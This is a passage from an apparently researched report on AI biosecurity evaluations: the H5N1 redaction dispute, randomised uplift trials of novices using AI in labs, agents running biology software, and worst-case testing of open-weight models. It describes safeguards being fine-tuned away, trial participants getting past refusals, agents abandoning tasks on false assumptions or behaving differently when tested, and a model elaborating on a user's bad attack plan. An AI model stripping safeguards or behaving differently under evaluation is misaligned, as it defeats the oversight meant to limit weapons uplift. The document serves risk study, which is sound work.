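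In December the panel proposed a partial release. The journals would print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the work. Officials would set up a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013) reprints the members' reasons. The panel was unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. Its members believed the world would benefit from a warning that such a virus was possible, and that the journals could give it without publishing the method.

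At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 participants read the two papers in full and shortened form and concluded that redacting them was "not viable". Health laboratories in many countries could use the details to watch for dangerous changes in the virus, and no system existed for sharing those details confidentially. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* noted that American and Dutch export rules were another obstacle to selective sharing.

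The panel met again in March to consider revised papers and new information, some of it classified. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarification. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and would help health officials prepare, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak for the findings to be useful soon. Both groups wanted a system of controlled access for future cases.

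In April the government accepted the panel's advice (The Scientist, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*), and both papers later appeared in full. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the panel had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*).

Much of the dispute was about whom the missing details would stop. Redaction would hardly slow specialists if they could fill the gaps themselves, and most novices couldn't have used the details anyway if the tacit-knowledge argument is right. Redaction would then have worked mainly against people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could follow the method but not reconstruct it, and nobody knew how many such people there were.

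The panel couldn't tell how much unwritten skill the work had required, because its members judged the written papers and spoke to the two lead scientists but didn't visit the laboratories or interview the teams in depth, as Vogel points out in International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*. Philip Egert notes in a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book that Fouchier's eight-page article rested on ten years of preparation and four of research.

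Partial release was easier in another case that Vogel mentions. In 2013, scientists in California reported a new strain of the botulism bacterium, whose toxin had no antidote, but withheld its genetic sequence. Leaving out specific data like this may work better than leaving out familiar methods, because readers can't deduce the data from the rest of the paper.

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government began to make these decisions before funding the research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days and ended up pausing it for a year. In 2013 the US health department adopted rules for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. One condition was that the researchers expected to share their results widely, so a project whose findings looked too dangerous to publish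 would not qualify. These rules and their successors up to 2024 cover only research the government funds.

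## Randomised trials of people using AI models in biology

Researchers who run an uplift trial can create the comparison group that historians of Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They divide recruits into groups at random, so the groups should be about equally able and determined at the start. They then give one group an extra aid and set everyone the same task. If one group does much better, the aid is the likely reason.

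In biology trials, one group usually gets access to AI models, while the control group can use the internet but not AI tools. Both groups can therefore find instructions online, and the difference between their results measures how much the models help beyond those instructions. The trials don't measure how much the instructions themselves help, because no group goes without them.

Some researchers give participants harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for weapons work, while others ask for answers or written plans, which experts mark.

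RAND and OpenAI both ran trials in 2024 that assessed written plans. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, and randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The models dated from the summer of 2023. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. People with its GPT-4 model wrote slightly more accurate answers, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

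### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026; "LLM" stands for large language model) reports the largest trial of practical work. Between June and August 2025, the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields.

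The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters. The results are therefore a better guide to the help people would get from an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, than to the help an ordinary subscriber would get.

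Participants worked alone, without a teacher or a protocol. The researchers told them only the goal of each task, and they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed a core series that stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't copy itself. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

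Active Site's own summary gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people without AI completed the core sequence, and four people with AI did. Hong and colleagues had named this as their main outcome before the trial began, so it is the result they could least have shaped afterwards. But it is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI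 and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimate that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it should be treated with caution, but it uses far more of the evidence than the nine successes alone. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

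The AI group also got further through the work. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the step than in the other group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This progress could matter more outside a trial, where people can keep working beyond eight weeks.

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and searched the web less than participants without it. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less. Those without it became more convinced over the same period that it would have helped.

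YouTube belongs to the instructions layer, and its videos can show novices, for example, what healthy cells look like. But the ranking is based only on participants' reports. The researchers didn't take YouTube away from anyone, so we can't tell from the trial how much uplift YouTube gave.

The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it. Like the former Soviet weapons scientist, they may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

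Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half didn't change their estimates, which is reasonable given how little the trial could rule out.

Before Active Site's trial, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten staff members who had never done this kind of laboratory work. They attempted a harmless procedure lasting several days, either with an AI model or with the internet alone. The people with AI did somewhat better, but with only ten participants, the difference could be due to chance.

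### Questions answered on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when they only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

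Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Dividing 17% by 5% gives an increase of about 3.4-fold. The novices with AI still got most answers wrong, although on many questions they scored only if they picked every correct statement.

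Experts who could use the internet but not AI also answered four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which probably lowered their scores.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with AI. On one set of questions about laboratory research, a model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. Many of the novices must have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it.

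AI gave no advantage on a long design problem. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the published paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants only had to read the right source, not search for it. If they are right, part of the uplift from AI on other problems came from finding and explaining instructions that were already public. The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task description and the models refused some requests.

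These models had their ordinary safeguards, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This is a poor result for the safeguards, even though some participants may have had trouble they didn't mention.

### Why the results differ

Both trials mainly used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why novices gained so much more on the computer.

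Part of the explanation is that a test gives credit for each right answer, while one failed step can ruin weeks of laboratory work. Experts also word the test questions and pick out the relevant facts, but a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the model's reply. Hong and colleagues point out that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and that those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

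The results for individual tasks only partly support the conclusion, which some commentators drew from the laboratory result, that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, and AI appeared to help most with this task, even though it was expected to depend heavily on skills that people learn from a teacher. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, although people can solve part of that task on a computer before starting the lab work.

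Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Many of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for assembling DNA had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, which made it seem that those who didn't complete the task had failed at the manual work.

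They attribute part of the problem to incorrect advice from the models. The 41% may make the manual work look easier than it was, because people who chose the right materials were probably more able in other ways too. Still, a large share of the failures happened in planning, where a better model could have prevented them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

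Active Site's percentages work out to 14 people with AI who produced the virus, compared with nine without it. Four of the 14 completed the whole core sequence, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are very small, but they would make sense if bad advice about DNA had held back people who were otherwise doing well.

### Writing a plan and improving one

In July 2026, Amazon and Nemesys Insights published a trial that distinguishes between asking an AI model for a plan and asking it to improve an existing one. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its participants were non-experts, most of whom had some relevant coursework.

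One group wrote a plan with an AI model, and another wrote one with ordinary internet search. A third group wrote a plan with internet search, then revised it with the model on a second day. The researchers measured how much the model helped people write a plan by comparing the first group's plans with all the plans the other two groups had written without it. They also compared the third group's plans before and after revision, to measure how much the model helped people improve a plan. Experts scored all the plans without knowing which ones people had written with AI.

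*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* counts uplift as material only if the same score improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the scale. The model met that standard in one of the four fields, but not in biology. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the standard when the researchers retested it.

In at least one field, the scores for help with writing and help with improving moved in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one of them could be misleading.

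Nobody came back for a second day without the model, so some of the third group's plans might have improved simply because their writers had another day to think. Requiring uplift in both comparisons reduces this problem, but the trial would have been stronger if the second group had also returned to revise its plans with internet search.

### Trials with PhD biologists

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Claude's maker Anthropic, with reporting a trial that tested its models with volunteers. The trial compared groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's early trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

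Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two trials with more skilled people. The participants had doctorates in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence. In one trial, they had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already described in the scientific literature. Experts checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

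The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group's protocols were also significantly better than those of a control group with only the internet, although that group had just six people. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and all but two of the Mythos group had at least four critical failures.

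So the model improved the documents, but none of them would have worked. A rough calculation shows why steady improvement can have little effect for a long time and then a large one. If all 18 possible critical failures were independent and equally likely, about one protocol in 3,700 would have none when the average was 6.6 per protocol, and about one in 140 when it was 4.3. Anthropic treats an average below 1.8 as notable, and at 1.8 about one protocol in seven would have no critical failures. Even a perfect protocol wouldn't be enough to cause harm, because someone would still have to carry it out.

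In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The trial had no control group, and outside experts compared the results with those from earlier models. The experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's bad idea when it should have challenged it.

Anthropic measures uplift in these evaluations against the tools available in 2023. This keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, but it doesn't measure how much releasing Mythos Preview adds to the uplift people can already get from other capable models.

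### Whether to test novices or experts

The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study and that experts will be the first to gain dangerous abilities from AI. A novice needs help with almost everything, and a model that gets one step wrong can ruin the project. Someone with training may need help with only a few steps and is more likely to notice bad advice. Skilled people could benefit for years before a trial shows a large effect on novices.

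In OpenAI's 2024 trial, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed and breadth, and that experts in neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

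Anthropic also asked over a dozen experts to probe Mythos Preview. Most thought it would save a specialist meaningful time, but none thought it matched a world-leading expert. Several said it helped most where the user knew least. One of them gave a good reason to doubt this. People find it harder to spot errors outside their own field, so a model's advice can seem better to them than it is.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that novices are still a concern, because the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills and inexperience therefore offers little protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

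In Active Site's trial, nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence of tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. This shows that a few beginners can teach themselves a good deal from public instructions. It doesn't show that they could have made a dangerous virus, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. These few are the novices who matter most, and average uplift may be a poor measure of how much AI helps them.

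There are far more novices than experts, so even a small rise in novices' success rate could produce more successes overall. Novices deserve a lot of attention if most of the danger comes from simple methods, but a trial with undergraduates won't measure the danger from methods that only a trained person could manage.

Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 from September 2026. Anthropic's assessments now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers want the company to run more of its evaluations with human participants.

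Trials with experts are harder to run. One objection in the discussion under the forum post is that experts differ too much for anyone to establish a fair baseline. A commenter replies that random assignment would probably deal with this if researchers could find about 100 experts. Anthropic's protocol groups had only six to 12 people each, and getting 100 experts into a laboratory for weeks would be harder than finding them. No published trial appears to have compared experts doing laboratory work with and without AI.

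### What the trials leave out

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can finish a laboratory trial. Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for the evaluation organisation METR that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether developers' quicker tests of each model are still a good guide. This would work only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once the weights are public.

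The published results are already old by this standard. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it thought the model fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapons. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected slow progress in the laboratory. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. But the forecasters had badly misjudged the first trial, and they made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues traced some of the failures to errors that newer models avoid.

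None of these trials varies instructions, tools and model weights separately. The groups with AI used models through a ready-made interface, so nobody had to run the weights themselves. The Beam trial compares two open-weight models with each other, which doesn't show how much access to weights helps. A laboratory trial could show more about the effect of instructions by adding a group with a good written protocol and demonstration videos but no AI. If that group did as well as the people with AI, the models' main contribution would be finding and explaining information that is already public. If it did worse, the models would be providing help that good instructions lack, such as explaining to a beginner why an experiment failed.

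## Tests of AI agents operating specialist biology software

The people in the laboratory trials asked chatbots for advice. Biologists also use AI models trained on biological data. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's shape, and other models design new proteins or estimate the effects of a mutation. Researchers publish the weights of many of these models, but few people know how to run them.

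### Chatbots for novices, biology models for experts

Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots would mainly help novices, by making existing knowledge easier to find and understand, while specialist biology models would mainly help experts, by letting them design things that nobody could design before. Other biosecurity researchers adopted this distinction. Sandbrink described many of these risks as still speculative.

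The second half of this division depended on the software being hard to use. Many biology tools have no convenient interface, and users have to pick the right tool, format their data, choose the settings and work out why a run failed. This takes some knowledge of biology and programming, so a novice with neither gained little from a tool that was free to download.

An AI agent can do much of the work of operating specialist biology software, because it can read the documentation, write the code and run it. Sandbrink expected that chatbots might one day let people use such tools in plain language. An agent that can do this in effect turns published weights into a packaged tool and makes expert tools usable by novices. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a small case study with no control group, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black found that an AI engineer with no biology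 training could adapt an open biology model with a coding agent's help, though they judge the present risk to be low.

### RAND's test of seven models

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study published in June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested how far agents could choose and run this software. They had in mind a user with a life sciences background but no experience with the tools, though no such user took part. They compared seven language models with one another, four closed and three open-weight, all dating from February to April 2026.

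In the first part, the agents had to choose a suitable tool. Lee and colleagues wrote 61 questions and asked each one twice, once with a list of 53 tools and once without. When a question named a function, such as designing a protein, many models scored about 80%. When a question described a biological project, most scores were between 30% and 70%. Closed models refused many of the project questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. But models that answered nearly everything also scored lower on these questions. The two kinds of question covered different things, so the project questions may simply have been harder.

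In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools, one that forecasts how viruses evolve and one that designs proteins. They had to use the forecasting tool to recreate results from its published paper, after the researchers had removed the relevant tables. They had to use the design tool to redesign a protein, such as green fluorescent protein, a harmless marker that glows. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task, with up to four hours per attempt.

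Most agents that accepted a task could complete it, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible attempt. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the protein task because it assumed the computer wasn't powerful enough, although it had been told that it was. Someone watching could have corrected this with one sentence, so the scores may understate what a person and an agent could do together. But the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial often did worse with a model than the model did alone, so a person's involvement doesn't always help.

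Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail improved the agents' results for the fluorescent protein but worsened them for a more complicated one. The test didn't measure how much an expert's knowledge still helps, because it allowed only one message, at the start. A real expert would also read the agent's work and object to its mistakes.

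Refusals made the results harder to interpret. Two of the strongest closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused or were blocked by their providers' filters on most of the tasks that involved viruses. The open-weight models rarely refused anything. The best of them were about as reliable as the closed models on the fluorescent protein task, but Lee and colleagues warn that this task was too easy to reveal a gap in design ability.

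Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may help non-experts use biology tools. This is a reasonable inference, but the study has no human baseline, which the researchers list as future work. A biology student with the manual and a couple of days might have completed the same tasks. The researchers had also installed both tools in advance, which removed a step that many beginners fail at. They tested each tool separately, whereas a real project would probably need several. The study may also understate what agents can do in practice, since nobody tried to get round a refusal or answered an agent's questions. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, which could make them look either more or less capable.

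### Agents against PhD biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing baseline. This benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives AI agents and human experts the same practical tasks. One task is to design pieces of DNA that join together correctly, and another is to write a program for a laboratory robot that measures and mixes liquids.

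The experts had doctorates in relevant fields or equivalent industry experience. They also had at least a year of experience in molecular biology and at least two years in Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and couldn't use AI. The researchers ran each of the eight models ten times on each task. A perfect score is 1.

| Who did the task | Designing DNA | Programming the robot |
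|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI, average | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| AI agents, lowest to highest | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Novices without AI, average | 0.17 | not tested |
| Novices with AI, average | 0.78 | not tested |

The range for designing DNA leaves out three models that refused more than half of the attempts. All eight models beat the median expert on both tasks, and six of them beat every expert at programming the robot.

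The experts' average score for designing DNA is misleading. Liu and colleagues' percentiles and margins of error imply that seven of the 12 experts scored zero or close to it, four scored about 0.75 and one scored 1. The experts who solved the problem therefore did about as well as the weaker agents, and the agents averaged higher because they rarely failed completely.

Many of the experts' failures may have had little to do with biology. Liu and colleagues required everyone to write code, but a biologist would normally do this task by hand or with a dedicated design program. A realistic baseline would have let the experts use such a program. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the agents outperformed the experts most consistently at coding. That advantage weakens the claim that agents are better biologists, but it supports the claim about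 specialist software, because programming is one of the skills that kept people from using it.

In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues gave novices the DNA design task. Novices with language models scored more than four times as high as those with only the internet, and much higher than the average expert in Liu and colleagues' study. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of novices becoming able to do an expert task. However, the groups were small, and these novices could already program. Someone who can neither program nor do biology might gain less.

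The two benchmarks also treat refusals differently. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of a model's score, while Lee and colleagues count them as failures, so a capable model that often refuses will look strong on the first benchmark and weak on the second. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns that the meaning of such results depends on choices like this, which evaluators often leave undocumented. Counting refusals as failures better shows what an ordinary user can get from a hosted model, while leaving them out is more informative about an open-weight model.

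### An old tool can gain new users

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that agents could lower the barriers to misuse by reducing the expertise that existing tools require, even if they don't advance biology. Testing an agent and a tool separately could miss this effect, so the brief calls for testing them together. It draws on expert consultations and cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that agents can already choose and operate tools, so it adds an interpretation but no second measurement.

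Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a spring review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), similarly concluded from interviews that general coding agents had by then made the code of biology tools more accessible than dedicated scientific agents had in mid-2025. Teran also heard that these agents' safeguards often hinder legitimate researchers. Some of the experts thought companies had paused efforts to connect language models to outside biology tools, perhaps out of caution.

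If agents do make old tools easier to use, a measurement of a tool's uplift can go out of date even if the tool doesn't change. In the imaginary home-video trial, a downloaded speech model raised the success rate of people with no other aid from 2% to 3%. Now suppose that an agent alone raises the rate to 4%, since it can't do much without a speech model, but that the agent and the model together raise it to 30%. The same weights that added 1 percentage point for people with no other aid would add 26 points for people with an agent.

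A developer who measured 1 point on release day was right at the time. The later increase may not be due entirely to the agent, which adds only 2 points for someone without the weights. Averaging each one's contribution over both orders of arrival attributes 13.5 points to the weights and 14.5 to the agent. The developer of the speech model couldn't have prevented the increase, and the developer of the agent may never have heard of the speech model.

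Researchers can separate an agent's contribution from that of the design tools by comparing the agent with a fixed program that uses the same tools. If both get the same result, the tools account for most of it. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) introduces 76 tasks with baselines for people and for methods that use no language model. To measure uplift for novices, researchers would also need to compare people who have the tools but no agent with people who have both.

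AI agents can also make written instructions more useful to novices. In a project on designing proteins that attach to chosen targets, Anthropic wrote a single set of instructions for its model Claude that contained the working knowledge needed for a whole design campaign. The instructions covered each stage, the open-source tools for it and the criteria for choosing which designs to test. A novice might not understand such a document but can still give it to an agent, so many people can use knowledge that an expert has written down only once.

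Nobody can retest every tool whenever a better agent appears. Lee and colleagues cite an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biology tools released since 2019. Pairing each with the seven models in their study would take over 7,700 tests, not counting combinations of tools. Evaluators will have to focus on the tools with the most potential for misuse, which is how Lee and colleagues chose their two. Tse and colleagues propose deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. Those triggers would have to include new agents as well as changes to the biology model itself. Developers who manage access to a biology model could still act on a worrying result.

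### What happens away from the computer

Running design software correctly doesn't guarantee a useful design. In a study by Lee and colleagues, agents designed fluorescent proteins, and software predicted that some would keep the overall shape of the original, but nobody made them to see whether they glowed. Researchers normally generate many candidates, filter them and test the best in a laboratory. Teran reports that biology models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data. An agent could therefore use a model correctly and still pass on a wrong prediction, which a novice could not recognise.

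Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials. The model calculated the amounts and wrote the program. When the program failed to start, the person passed back the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs joined the DNA correctly. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, apparently because it had to keep revising the program until it ran, whereas in simulation it hadn't always checked its work.

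These runs show that robots can sometimes replace manual skill. But they covered only one routine procedure, using materials from a kit, and a person set everything out. Companies are automating more of the work, and Teran describes a collaboration in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But most commercial automated laboratories can run only particular workflows and can't switch between tasks as a human researcher would. SecureBio says that ABC-Bench covers a small part of what a biological attack would require, and that its results don't show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for making a weapon.

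Computer tests are still worth running because they are much cheaper than laboratory trials and easier to repeat. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* adds that they can help rule a capability out. An agent that can't operate a tool under favourable conditions is unlikely to help a novice use it successfully. This reasoning fails if the agent refused the task or was poorly set up, because a low score is then weak evidence of what the agent can do.

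High scores are harder to interpret, because models that did well on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Teran therefore considers trials with people much more informative about risk than typical benchmarks. None of the agent studies had novices design something with an agent and then make it themselves, so they don't show how often a novice could successfully make a design that did well in computer tests.

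## Tests of open-weight models against those already available

A laboratory trial takes months, and developers can't recall a model's weights once they have published them. Before a release, they therefore usually run narrower tests on a computer to find out what the model would add to the open-weight models people already have. A model that is only as good as those gives a would-be attacker little that is new, but one that is clearly better at something dangerous gives that ability to everyone who downloads it.

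The comparison has to account for how other people could modify the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and in earlier open releases they estimated the risk largely from how often a model refused. But a refusal rate describes only the model as published, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away or fine-tune the model to do better at a particular task.

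### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The first large study to start from the worst case was OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods to stop gpt-oss from refusing requests and to make versions of it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability.

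The study compared gpt-oss's results with those of three open-weight models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. The comparison with o3 therefore tested gpt-oss against a fixed limit.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The exception was a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, on which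 gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before fine-tuning.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or abandoned a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts might be practical offline, but on a live system they would probably reveal the attacker.

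Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This makes their conclusion about marginal risk more convincing. They may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. An attacker with a better agent a year later could get more capability from the same weights.

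In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a "moving target", under its own rules and without external oversight. SecureBio helped with the testing, but OpenAI alone made the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. People have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, so OpenAI was right not to rely on the model's refusals.

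### How far open models have moved since

The models in OpenAI's comparison soon fell behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability, on which gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, scores 147.3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, within nine months of gpt-oss, scores 151.6, although its uncertainty range overlaps with o3's. The index doesn't measure dangerous abilities separately, so Kimi K2.6's score isn't evidence that it would have crossed OpenAI's threshold in biology.

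Closed models have improved too, and estimates of how far open models trail them vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or on similar ones, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

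*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On short tasks, the best open model AISI tested in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed model it matched.

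AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without supervision. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk of releasing a model just because it is weaker than the best closed ones.

### Inkling and Beam

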